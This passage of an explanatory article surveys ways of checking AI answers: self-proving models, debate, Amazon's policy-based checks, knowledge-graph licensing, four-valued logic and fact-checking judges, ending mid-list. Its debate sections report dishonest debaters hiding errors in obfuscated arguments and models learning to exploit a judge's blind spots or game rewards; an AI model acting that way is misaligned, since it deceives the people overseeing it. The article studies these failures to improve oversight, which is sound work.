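The theorem doesn't establish whether any prover can do the work in a reasonable time. It also applies only to questions with an exact mathematical definition, and undecidable statements are outside PSPACE. The method does have some practical application, however. *iSMC* (2026) describes a model checker (a program that tests whether a system's design has a required property) that certifies its results by interactive proof.

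### Models that prove their own answers

A language model could play the prover. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, begin with a checker V written by people for one kind of question. V must accept every correct answer from an honest prover. For any wrong answer, it may accept with probability at most s, even if the prover knows V's code and has unlimited computing power. A model is β-self-proving if

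Pr[V accepts the model's answer and proof] ≥ β

for questions drawn at random from a given distribution. It must then be correct at least β − s of the time.

The number β is an average over questions, like an accuracy score, whereas the limit s holds for every question. If s is tiny, the user has good reason to rely on an answer that V accepts, however poor the model is on average.

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. For 212 and 159, it is 53. The certificate is a pair of whole numbers, 1 and −1, that satisfy 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53. The checker confirms this equation and that 53 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, 53, so none can be larger. Every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53, so the checker can't be made to accept a smaller common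 divisor, such as 1, and its s is zero.

The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs. One method trained the model on examples of valid proofs. A second then rewarded the model whenever the checker accepted a proof it had written. A third added intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to calculate the greatest common divisor, to the examples.

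| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof | Correct but not proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – | – |
| Valid proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% | 38.5% |
| Valid proofs, then rewards from the checker | 98.9% | 78.3% | 20.6% |
| Valid proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% | 2.6% |

For the model trained on plain proofs, a rejection was weak evidence that an answer was wrong, since about 97% of the rejected answers were correct. For the best model, about a third of the rejected answers were wrong. Better proofs thus make both acceptance and rejection more useful, even though the best model gave slightly fewer correct answers than the model that never learned to write proofs. The best model also proved answers for pairs that need more steps of Euclid's algorithm than its training examples showed, so it had not simply learned to copy out the steps.

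The experiment shows that a model can learn to supply certificates, but not that it can do so for hard questions. Euclid's algorithm is fast, and the proof is a single message with no questions from the checker. The method also requires a separate model for each kind of question. The run that used rewards from the checker took more than a month, while runs with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes each.

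For most of a chatbot's claims, the main obstacle is building the checker V, because somebody has to define a correct answer and prove that V rejects wrong ones. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains the checker as well as the prover, so nobody has to write one by hand. But a trained checker doesn't come with a proof that it rejects every wrong answer, so this approach loses the guarantee that made interactive proofs attractive.

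### Debate before a human judge

Debate is meant to keep the guarantee while using human judgment for questions that nobody can define exactly. Two models argue about an answer, and a person decides who wins. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One model writes the code, and the other objects that a function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, the second disputes a call to a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the documentation describes a different version. The judge then only has to check which version is installed.

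In debate, the opponent is supposed to find the flaw in a false claim, instead of random numbers exposing it as in sum-check. The final question for the judge can be anything a person can assess, such as whether an explanation is clear. The original 2018 proposal included a proof that debate can settle any question in PSPACE before a judge with limited computing power. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to inspect only a small part of the transcript, even for complex tasks.

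#### Obfuscated arguments

The 2018 proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano explain why this matters in *Debate update* (2020), using the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. The honest debater says that it has prime factors smaller than itself, because a fast test shows that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater says that it has none below some number X and none above X. Both know that one of the two claims about X must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without learning where the factors are. If the debate moves to one half of the range, the dishonest debater splits it again. Nearly every range small enough for the judge to check contains no factor, so the judge is unlikely to find the error in the dishonest argument.

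Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn that testing for primes is much easier than factoring. But in debates between people about physics, they found that a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every question they studied. The debater would choose a plausible subclaim that had about an even chance of being true if the main answer was wrong, argue that it supported the answer, and repeat. After enough rounds, the debater had probably made several false claims without knowing which they were.

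They conclude that if the debaters can only do polynomial-time computation, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which are claims that a debater could establish with a single message to a checker who uses random numbers. In theory, debate between realistic models would then establish little more than a one-message certificate could.

#### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by no longer requiring the opponent to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, only estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimate as the standard. Alice gains if she correctly predicted the direction of Bob's error and loses if she did not.

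Suppose Alice divides the numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claims that none contains a prime factor. Bob knows that one range must contain one, but not which, so he gives each range a 90% probability of having no factor. In a simplified game with one round, Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low. If the range has no factor, she gains 0.1, and if it has one, she loses 0.9. Since she can't locate the factor either, her expected gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so she no longer benefits from obfuscation.

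In the full protocol, Bob can provably keep a dishonest Alice's average gain small using not much more computing power than she has, provided that each claim has few subclaims. The bound on his extra computation contains the factor 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten.

An honest Alice needs an argument that is stable as well as correct, because a correct but unstable argument may lose. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some fairly small number ρ. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works. A quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. A mathematical proof with 1,000 steps fails if any one of them is wrong, so ρ is 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a future protocol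 could require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest.

The theory is recent, and a July 2026 revision corrects an error that the definition of stability caused in the main theorem of an earlier version. The theory also guarantees only that the rewards push a model towards correct answers on average over many debates, not that the judge's verdict on any one question is right. Unlike a self-proving model, debate therefore doesn't give a user a certificate for a particular answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) lists the average-case guarantee among the protocol's limitations and proposes a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems.

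#### What the judge still has to get right

The proofs treat the judge as an oracle that correctly answers any sufficiently small question. But people make mistakes, and a model can learn to steer debates towards a mistake that most judges share. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for a person who carries out a check wrongly, although it studies conversations with one model rather than debates. It also cites experiments in which judges did better with two opposing models than with a single adviser assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

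Debate also depends on a lie being harder to defend than to refute. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) supports this, since it found that models argued most persuasively for positions they held. Training can weaken the honest side's advantage, though. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), debate made models less likely to game their rewards, but learning to persuade the judge of a true solution seemed much harder than learning to exploit the judge's blind spots. Word limits stopped one such exploit but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors.

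Many experiments use a weaker language model as the judge because people are slow and expensive, but the model may be a poor substitute. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that people revised their mistaken judgments after a debate and weaker models didn't. Results with model judges may therefore underestimate how much debate helps people.

A judge can reach the right verdict and still form a false impression. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can choose which true statements to make and how to frame them, and that these choices may influence the judge's later decisions.

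The proofs also assume that each small question has one right answer. If a debate about the minimum wage comes down to whether 5,000 lost jobs are "many", the winner may depend on which economist is judging.

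## Claims checked against written rules and databases

A checker can settle the web shop's refund claim without a human judge once someone has written the policy and a few dates in a formal language. Under the policy, customers get a refund if they return goods "within 30 days", but not later. This customer ordered on 1 March, received the parcel on 5 March and returned it on 2 April, which is 32 days after the order and 28 days after delivery.

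The policy doesn't specify when the 30 days begin, so the translator has to choose:

- Counting from the order: refund owed ↔ return date − order date ≤ 30
- Counting from delivery: refund owed ↔ return date − delivery date ≤ 30

The symbol ↔ means "exactly when". If the days count from the order, the condition is 32 ≤ 30, which is false, so the checker refutes the claim. If they count from delivery, the condition is 28 ≤ 30, and the checker proves the claim. Both verdicts are sound because each follows from its rule and the dates. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) points out that a solver certifies only that its verdict follows from the rule and facts it is given.

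A smaller mistake by the translator, writing "if" instead of "exactly when", also changes the result because the rule no longer covers late returns. If the checker counts from the order, it could then neither prove nor refute the claim.

### How Amazon checks answers against a policy

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service, Automated Reasoning checks, that compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. Its developers, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, first described it in a preprint. According to a later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, it works in these steps:

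1. A language model goes through the policy passage by passage and turns it into variables and rules. The service then merges variables from different passages that seem to mean the same thing.
2. Someone who knows the policy can read the rules in structured English, try out test questions and correct mistakes. This step is optional.
3. Three language models separately translate the customer's question and the chatbot's answer into premises (the facts of the case) and a conclusion.
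4. A solver compares the three translations. Unless all three agree, the default result is "translation ambiguous".
5. The solver tests the premises and the conclusion against the rules.

The last step has four main outcomes, where M stands for the rules, P for the premises and C for the conclusion. The examples assume that the shop counts from delivery.

| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
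| Impossible | M rules out P | "You returned the parcel before it arrived, so you are owed a refund" |
| Invalid | M and P imply that C is false | "It arrived on 1 March and you returned it on 2 April, so you are owed a refund" |
| Valid | M and P imply C | "It arrived on 5 March and you returned it on 2 April, so you are owed a refund" |
| Satisfiable | M and P imply neither | "You returned it on 2 April, so you are owed a refund" |

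The solver checks for "impossible" first, because premises that contradict the rules would imply any conclusion.

An and colleagues illustrate "satisfiable" with a park's admission fees. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a visit in the low season, and the chatbot says no. The fee is $37.50, less a 40% discount, plus $10 for processing the discount and 10% tax, which comes to $35.75. But visitors can also buy credits for 60 cents each that are worth a dollar at the gate. Using credits reduces the discount to 25%, yet with 15 of them the total is $35.34, which the senior can afford. Two Claude models accepted the chatbot's answer, while the solver found this counterexample.

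The verdict was still "satisfiable" rather than "invalid" because the formal rules don't specify how many credits the visitor uses. The visitor would call the answer wrong, since she wanted to know whether there was any way to get in.

#### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and repeated the figure ten months later in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The figure is AWS's own, and the service's documentation doesn't include it. It most likely refers to what the developers call soundness, which they put at over 99%.

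An and colleagues use the word for a rate, not an absolute guarantee. The rate is 1 minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals. They tested the service on 563 questions and answers about 59 documents, three times each.

| | Correct answers | Answers that were wrong or didn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 169 | 10 |
| Not approved | 962 | 548 |

The service made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, which gives a soundness of 99.4%. Soundness counts only wrong approvals against a checker, so one that never approved anything would score 100%. The service approved only 14.9% of the correct answers, and its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

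An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention, so they also report the share of correct answers approved. They chose the measure because companies running chatbots wanted to know how likely any given request was to get a wrong approval. But a customer who sees an answer marked "valid" wants to know how often such answers are right. Of the 179 answers marked "valid", 169 (94.4%) were right, so about one in 18 was wrong.

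For comparison, three learned judges that had to agree made 30 wrong approvals, but they also approved more than twice as many correct answers, and 92.4% of their approvals were right. Wrong approvals therefore fell from 30 to 10 mostly because fewer answers were approved, and only slightly because approvals were right more often. The test used formal policies that no human had corrected. Most of the bad answers were good ones altered mechanically, so the results may differ for mistakes that chatbots make in practice.

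When the service does not approve an answer, the chatbot can use the solver's feedback to revise it. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of "valid" answers from 9% to 46%. Repeated revision could also get a wrong answer approved. For 14 questions that people had marked as unanswerable from the documents, the service approved one answer after up to ten rounds, while four competing methods approved between 9 and 14.

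#### Ambiguity in the policy

The three translations in step 3 protect against misreading the answer, but step 1 has already fixed the meaning of the policy. If the formal policy counts from the order date, three perfect translations of the refund answer will produce a sound verdict of "invalid". Somebody has to notice in step 2 that the policy is ambiguous.

An and colleagues tried this with Ryanair's refund policy. The policy mentions a possible refund after a delay of at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who flew anyway qualify. It also begins with a general rule that passengers who miss a flight that operated get no refund, and lists exceptions much later. The first formal version treated both the rule and the exceptions as absolute, so the service labelled a correct answer about denied boarding "impossible" and identified the two conflicting rules. Several hours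 of human correction raised the number of correct answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. This is encouraging, but only about a third of the tests were new to the corrected version. Even if 14% of approvals were wrong in the long run, 20 approvals in a row would all be correct about one time in 20.

A policy can also lack a variable for something important. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims the right to submit homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the service may approve the claim.

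Software can help find ambiguities. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) has a language model formalize each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine several times, with settings that encourage variety. If the versions of a requirement differ, a solver can look for a case in which they give different results. For the refund policy, a return on 2 April is such a case. A test that only compared verdicts for a return on 20 March would miss the ambiguity, because the customer gets a refund under both rules.

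*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett) translates provisions of two Texas codes into logic, back into English and into logic again, then compares the two formal versions. This round trip is less suitable for catching an error in the first translation. If that translation wrongly counted a 30-day deadline from the order, the rule would probably come back as "within 30 days of the order", which translates into the same rule, so the test would pass.

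Repeated formalization fails when every version contains the same assumption. *FCP* (2026) reports such a case in a system that checks generated programs against written requirements. A gift card has a $500 cap and earns a $5 bonus for any load of $100 or more, and the program must reject a load that would take the card over the cap. Under a literal reading, only the load counts toward the cap, so the program must accept $495.01 on an empty card. Two independent formalizers and all three models that wrote programs also counted the bonus, and the system wrongly certified three programs that reject this load. It had flagged the wording as ambiguous in only one of the two affected requirements. A stricter rule removed the three false certificates and kept 84 of the 87 true ones.

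The literal reading may not be the right one, though, since it makes the program accept a load whose bonus then breaks the cap. The shop's owner could settle the question in a sentence. A solver can show her the case where the readings differ, but she has to choose between them.

### A database as the source of truth

Many of a chatbot's factual sentences involve no rules at all, such as a sentence about the length of a river. A knowledge graph stores facts of this kind as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, for example (Colorado River, length, 2,334,000 metres). Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, let a chatbot state only what such a graph contains. Their Licensing Oracle works as follows:

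1. The system finds the part of the graph that is relevant to a question and gives it to a language model, which writes an answer.
2. A smaller model extracts the claims in the answer as triples.
3. A program looks up each triple in the graph. If one is missing, the user gets "I don't know" instead of the answer.
4. The program also checks seven constraints, for example that a river's source is higher than its mouth. Any violation leads to "I don't know" too.
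5. If every claim passes, the user sees the answer.

Most of the experiments used a graph with 118,047 triples about rivers in the United States. The data came mainly from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite alone | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with retrieved documents | 89.5% |
| Graph retrieval with the Licensing Oracle | 89.1% |

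The Oracle system scored 89.0% on 595 questions about which philosophers influenced one another. The number of questions varied between systems, and each experiment ran only once.

Nearly all the improvement in accuracy comes from looking things up, since ordinary retrieval did just as well. The Oracle is supposed to help with the remaining questions by giving no answer rather than a wrong one. Ackermann and Emanuilov report no false answers to questions the graph couldn't support, and they write that the system "achieves zero hallucinations".

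These perfect scores follow almost directly from the definitions. A refusal counts as appropriate if the claim doesn't follow from the graph, and the system refuses when the claim isn't in the graph. The evaluation also assumes that step 2 never makes a mistake. An extractor might overlook the "not" in "The Colorado is not 2,334 km long", and the system would then find the triple in the graph and let the sentence through. The system also reportedly rejected only 50% of the claims that violated a constraint, which is hard to explain because step 4 should stop all of them.

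In the notation Γ ⊢ φ, Γ is the graph and each approved claim φ is one of its members. This is the shortest kind of proof, and it has the same weakness as proving the Eiffel Tower's height from a record of its height. If the graph has the wrong length for a river, the system will approve the wrong length and reject the right one. Ackermann and Emanuilov used a language model to fill gaps in the data. About 15% of the graph's attributes came from that model, and the system treats any figure the model invented as true.

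"Zero hallucinations" therefore means that no approved claim departs from the graph. In the ordinary sense of "hallucination", the rate also depends on how accurate the graph is. If 2% of the triples are wrong and users ask about all of them equally often, about 2% of the approved one-fact answers will be false, even if every other part works perfectly. A follow-up paper, *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), goes further and calls the Oracle an "epistemic arbiter" that determines whether a factual claim is true, but the Oracle can only determine whether the claim is in the database.

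Checking claims against a knowledge graph is still useful because people can correct a graph more precisely than they can correct a language model's training. When someone discovers a wrong length in the graph, they can correct that triple, and every later answer will have the right figure.

### When a record is missing

Suppose the shop doesn't pay refunds twice, and its ledger contains no earlier refund for this order. Under a closed-world reading, any basic fact that isn't in the database is false, so the customer hasn't had a refund and the proof can continue. Under an open-world reading, a missing record doesn't prove that no refund was paid, so the claim stays unproved.

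The closed-world reading is reasonable for a ledger in which the shop enters every refund, or for a railway timetable, where a train that isn't listed doesn't run. The same reading would be a mistake for the river graph, because Wikipedia's editors have never tried to list every tributary of every stream. The Licensing Oracle avoids this mistake by answering "I don't know" when a triple is missing.

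An open-world checker, however, can't confirm most negative claims. A graph may list a river's tributaries, but it rarely contains a triple stating that there are no others. Claims with "only", "every" or a total have the same problem. *interwhen* (2026) turns policies into checking programs. One of its rules, taken from a test of customer-service agents, requires credit for a cancelled order to go only to the original payment source. To prove that a shop obeyed this rule, a checker needs a list of all the refunds, and somebody has to vouch that the list is complete.

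Adding a record can also invalidate a closed-world verdict, whereas adding a premise never invalidates a proof in classical logic. If the shop pays the refund this afternoon and enters it in the ledger, this morning's conclusion that the customer hasn't received one no longer follows. A certificate that relies on missing records therefore has to identify the version of the database it used.

### When records contradict each other

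The shop recorded that the parcel arrived on 5 March. Suppose the courier recorded 2 March, which would make the return a day late. If both dates are premises, along with the rule that a parcel arrives only once, the premises contradict each other, and classical logic can prove any statement from them. It can prove that the customer is owed a refund, that the customer is not owed one, and even something false and unrelated, such as that the Eiffel Tower is 12 metres tall.

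In the 1970s the logician Nuel Belnap described how a computer could reason in this situation. His logic keeps the evidence for a claim separate from the evidence against it, so a claim can have one of four values.

| Evidence for | Evidence against | Value | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True | The customer ordered on 1 March |
| No | Yes | False | The customer ordered in February |
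| Yes | Yes | Both | The return came within 30 days of delivery |
| No | No | Neither | The parcel was damaged |

The conflict now affects only claims that depend on the delivery date. But some familiar inferences no longer work, such as concluding B from "A or B" and "not A". If the records support both A and "not A", "A or B" may hold only because of A, and B may be false.

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, use a language model in place of the records. They ask it separately whether it can verify a claim and whether it can refute it. The model could do neither for the claim that America was discovered in 1492, because the answer depends on whether the indigenous peoples and the Norse count as discoverers. Each question can result in yes, no or no usable reply, so a claim can have nine values instead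 of Belnap's four.

Allen and colleagues prove that reasoning with these values is still sound and complete. The proof requires each basic claim to keep the same value throughout, so the system stores the model's verdict permanently. Soundness covers only the steps from the stored verdicts to the conclusions. If the model wrongly verifies a claim, the system keeps the mistake and can reach false conclusions from it through valid reasoning.

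The approach works better for finding errors. In the 2026 journal version of their paper, Allen and colleagues apply it to 228 statements about drug safety, from which the reasoner derived 712 more. The system found 92 contradictions, including derived statements that opioids are not addictive and that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma. These contradictions showed editors where to check for errors, and the rest of the knowledge base stayed usable. In tests on factual questions, asking for verification and refutation separately scored about 6 percentage points higher than asking once, but the system left more questions unanswered.

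### Certificates for parts of an answer

An answer with many claims can look well supported even when the evidence contradicts one of them. In Koomullil's example, a treatment recommendation has 95% support, but the drug's official label, which the system itself retrieved, contradicts the remaining claim that the patient's kidney function is good enough for the drug. Koomullil's certificates give each claim one of Belnap's four values, and Lean checks that the system blocks the answer if the claims with evidence against them carry too much weight. The system can instead release the weightiest set of claims that passes and log the rest.

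In a trial on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents to answer, the certificate caught every contradiction that Koomullil had planted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the sound answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block 26.6% of the sound answers to catch as many contradictions. Koomullil had revised the hypotheses after earlier rounds, so the result needs repeating on other data.

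Lean certifies the totals and the decision to block, but not that the system split the answer into the right claims or that a passage supports a claim rather than contradicting it. Language models or people make those judgments, and if one of them misreads the drug label, Lean will certify a wrong total. The framework declares five assumptions of this kind as named axioms, so they at least appear when a user lists what a certificate depends on. Dropping claims is also risky, because it may remove a warning from an answer whose remaining sentences are all well supported.

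A certificate for a quotation can be much simpler. It identifies the document and the position of the quoted words, and a program compares the characters. This catches invented quotations but not those that mislead by omitting context. For example, the words "entitled to a refund" from Ryanair's policy would pass the check, even though the full sentence is about passengers who are not entitled to one.

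Numbers need more flexibility because people round them. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes that a model attach each number it writes to a record containing the indicator, country, year, value and unit. Before the answer appears on the screen, a separate program compares the number with the record. It marks the number as verified if the two match in a way that the application allows:

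- exactly
- after rounding to a set number of decimal places
- after converting a unit such as "thousand"
- within a set margin, if the text includes a word such as "about"

A number without a record gets no mark, even if the model writes "verified" or a tick beside it. The program can't check whether the model attached records to all the numbers it could have, so a missing mark doesn't mean the number is wrong.

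Whether a claim passes depends heavily on the rule used to check it. The World Bank's figure for economic growth in the Philippines in 2024 is 5.7%. Solatorio, who works at the Bank, cites a chatbot answering 6% as an example of the small errors that erode trust. But if the application allows rounding to whole numbers, 6% is marked as verified. Readers need to know which rule applied to understand what "verified" means.

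The comparison also doesn't cover the words around the number. If a model writes that Vietnam's economy grew by 5.7% and attaches the Philippine record, the number still gets its mark because the values match. Readers who open the record will see the wrong country, but the mark is meant to make opening it unnecessary. A data provider can add a digital signature to show that a record comes from the World Bank and that nobody has altered it since. The signature can't show that the Bank's growth figure is right, and Solatorio does not claim that the data are true.

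## Claims about the world and the evidence for them

The model's claim that the Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall is true, but it would have been false at the start of 2022. On 15 March of that year, a helicopter lowered a digital radio antenna onto the top. The antenna raised the Tower's height from 324 to 330 metres, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *The Eiffel Tower grows even taller, thanks to new antenna* (2022). Reuters' *Eiffel Tower grows six metres after new antenna attached* (2022) gives the same new height.

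The sentence also leaves open where the Tower ends. The Council on Vertical Urbanism's *Eiffel Tower* lists three heights:

- 330 metres to the highest point of any kind, including antennas
- 300 metres to the architectural top, which excludes antennas and flagpoles
- 276 metres to the highest occupied floor

The Council ranks tall buildings by the second kind of height, so someone who answers "300 metres" isn't necessarily wrong. Even 330 metres is rounded, because an iron structure of this size grows by about ten centimetres when it warms by 30 °C.

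A precise version of the claim is that the Eiffel Tower's height to the tip has been 330 metres, to the nearest metre, since 15 March 2022. A checker still can't derive this. Suppose someone adds a symbol h, for the Tower's height in metres, to the language of arithmetic. The axioms don't contain h, so they are consistent with both h = 330 and h = 324, and a sound checker can prove neither.

Published sources disagree on the Eiffel Tower's height. Great Towers' *Eiffel Tower* still gives it as "324 meters today!", and Paris Digest's *Eiffel Tower facts and history* gives 324 metres on a page that includes visitor numbers for 2024. Sources also disagree on the Tower's earlier growth. RedTech's *Sky High DAB Powerup in Paris* lists antennas that added 18.7 metres in 1957 and 5.3 metres in 2000, which implies an original height of 300 metres. Radio World's *A DAB+ Boost Adds 6 Meters to Eiffel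 Tower* gives the 1889 height as 312 metres and dates the first of these antennas to 1959. The two original heights may differ only because one includes a flagpole.

### Checking an answer against sources

Fact-checking software does roughly what a careful reader would do with these pages. For example, it might check the answer "The Eiffel Tower, which opened in 1889, is 330 metres tall. It is the tallest structure in Paris."

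1. A language model splits the answer into claims that each state one thing, here the opening date, the height and the comparison with other structures. It replaces "it" with "the Eiffel Tower", so that each claim makes sense alone.
2. A search program looks for relevant passages, either in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or on the open web.
3. A learned judge compares each claim with the passages and decides whether they support it, contradict it or do neither.
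4. A program adds up the verdicts. It may report the share of supported claims, or withhold the answer if any claim fails.

If the search finds only the Great Towers page, the judge will correctly conclude that the page contradicts the claim about the height, and the software will mark a true sentence as wrong. *R2VC* (2026), which describes a fact-checking system and classifies its errors, lists two other common problems. The search may return passages about something with a similar name, such as the half-size copy of the Tower in Las Vegas, or the claim may lack a time frame, so no passage can settle it.

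Some methods use no sources. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri et al., 2023) had one model cross-examine another about its claim and look for contradictions. When a model claimed that Augustus was the first Roman emperor with a beard, the examiner asked whether emperors commonly wore beards, and the answers undermined the claim. In one test, ChatGPT examined its own answers several times and went with the majority verdict. It caught 84% of the false claims, and 87% of the claims it rejected were false. But more than half of its original claims were false, so roughly 18% of those that passed were still false. A model can also be consistently wrong. One trained only on text from before March 2022 might give the Eiffel Tower's outdated height of 324 metres every time.

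#### FActScore and SAFE

An influential early version of the four steps is FActScore. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, define the score of an answer y as

f(y) = (number of claims in y that the source supports) / (number of claims in y).

A model's score is its average over the questions it answers. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and had human annotators check the claims against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Models have changed too much since then for these figures to describe current ones.

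The definition deliberately replaces truth with support from a source that users trust. It assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps these assumptions. They are reasonable for biographies and Wikipedia, but web pages can contradict each other, as those about the Eiffel Tower do. The score also ignores omissions, so a model can raise it by including only claims in which it has high confidence.

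A claim can count as an error just because it isn't in Wikipedia. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that annotators had labeled unsupported, including one that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity. His Wikipedia page doesn't mention any donations, but he may well have made some. The annotators were mistaken about three of the 30 claims, and in one case Wikipedia was wrong.

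Human annotation cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, whose estimate of a model's overall score was off by less than 2%. It could still have judged fewer than 98% of the individual claims correctly, because opposite mistakes cancel out in the average. A judge that approves ten false claims and rejects ten true ones still gets the overall score exactly right. The automatic version is therefore accurate enough to compare models, but not to certify a particular sentence.

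SAFE (2024) checks claims against the web instead of Wikipedia, mostly by matching them with short extracts from search results. This works for simple facts, but a sentence in a research report may depend on several full papers. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that reads whole documents, generates follow-up questions about their details and searches again if the evidence is insufficient. The system was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE on sentences from AI-written research reports.

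### How accurate the judges are

Researchers score a judge by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, usually from people. These labels are often wrong, and the judges are now good enough for these errors to matter.

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. In each example, a model acting as judge only has to decide whether a document supports a statement. The best judge, OpenAI's o1 with nine worked examples in its prompt, had a macro F1 of 88.7. This is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, supported and unsupported. Each F1 score combines the share of the judge's uses of a label that are correct with the share of that label's cases it finds. On a subset that requires more complex reasoning, including about tables, o1 scored only 75.1. Newer models may do better.

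Seo and colleagues searched for bad labels by selecting examples where a model disagreed with the label and three further checks by language models found the model's reasoning sound. People then inspected the 344 selected examples. The label was wrong in 117, and another 159 were ambiguous, for instance because a document used a football club's nickname without explaining it. The model was clearly wrong in only 68. Together, the mislabelled and ambiguous examples made up about 16% of the collection. Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the original benchmarks, because the researchers had already filtered the examples. Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples moved one specialised judge from second place to fifth. The method couldn't detect a wrong label if all the models agreed with it.

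Experts make mistakes too, especially on difficult material. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check sentences from research reports in their own fields, and secretly included sentences whose correct labels the researchers already knew. The specialists were right about only 60.8% of these. Four out of five of the planted sentences contained an error, so rejecting all of them would have scored 80%. The specialists must have accepted at least about a quarter of the sentences with errors, even if they wrongly rejected every sound one.

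The specialists did much better when they reviewed arguments instead of starting from scratch. Whenever a fact-checking system disagreed with a label, it had to submit evidence, and a specialist decided whether to change the label. After four rounds with increasingly capable systems, accuracy on the planted sentences reached 90.9%. However, only disagreements lead to a review, so nobody rechecks a wrong label if the system makes the same mistake.

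A judge also needs the right passages. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found that language models were 14 to 22 percentage points more accurate when given passages known to be relevant than when given passages found by a search. The search worked especially poorly for climate claims, because people make them in everyday language while scientific abstracts use technical terms. Many of the remaining errors were in choosing between "refuted" and "not enough information", where the labels themselves were unclear.

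Claims about news are harder still to judge. For *NewsBench* (2026), Wilde, Fisher and colleagues had fact-checking specialists label about 300 claims from chatbots' answers on politics and current events. A judge built from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, with access to the web, reached a macro F1 of only 0.69, where 1 is perfect. Agreement among the specialists was also low, at 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Wilde and colleagues then examined more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and the specialists true. In about 60% of them, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous, so the score of 0.69 probably understates how good the judge is.

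The specialists had instructions to mark a claim "false" only if clear evidence contradicted it and "true" otherwise, even if the claim was ambiguous. The claim about Kang Ji-hwan's donations would therefore count as true in NewsBench and as an error in FActScore.

As with the tests of translations, how far a user can trust an approved claim also depends on how many claims were false to begin with. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of true claims and rejects 80% of false ones. If 5% of a chatbot's claims are false, only about 1% of the accepted claims will be false. If half its claims are false, as they may be on obscure subjects, about 18% of the accepted claims will be false.

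### A guarantee that holds on average

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that lets a chatbot's operator choose the error rate in advance. The method deletes doubtful claims from the chatbot's answers until what remains of them is entirely correct at least, say, 90% of the time. It applies conformal prediction, a statistical technique that works with any model, however good or bad.

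1. The operator collects n questions of the kind that users ask and gets the model's answers. People mark every claim in these calibration answers as right or wrong.
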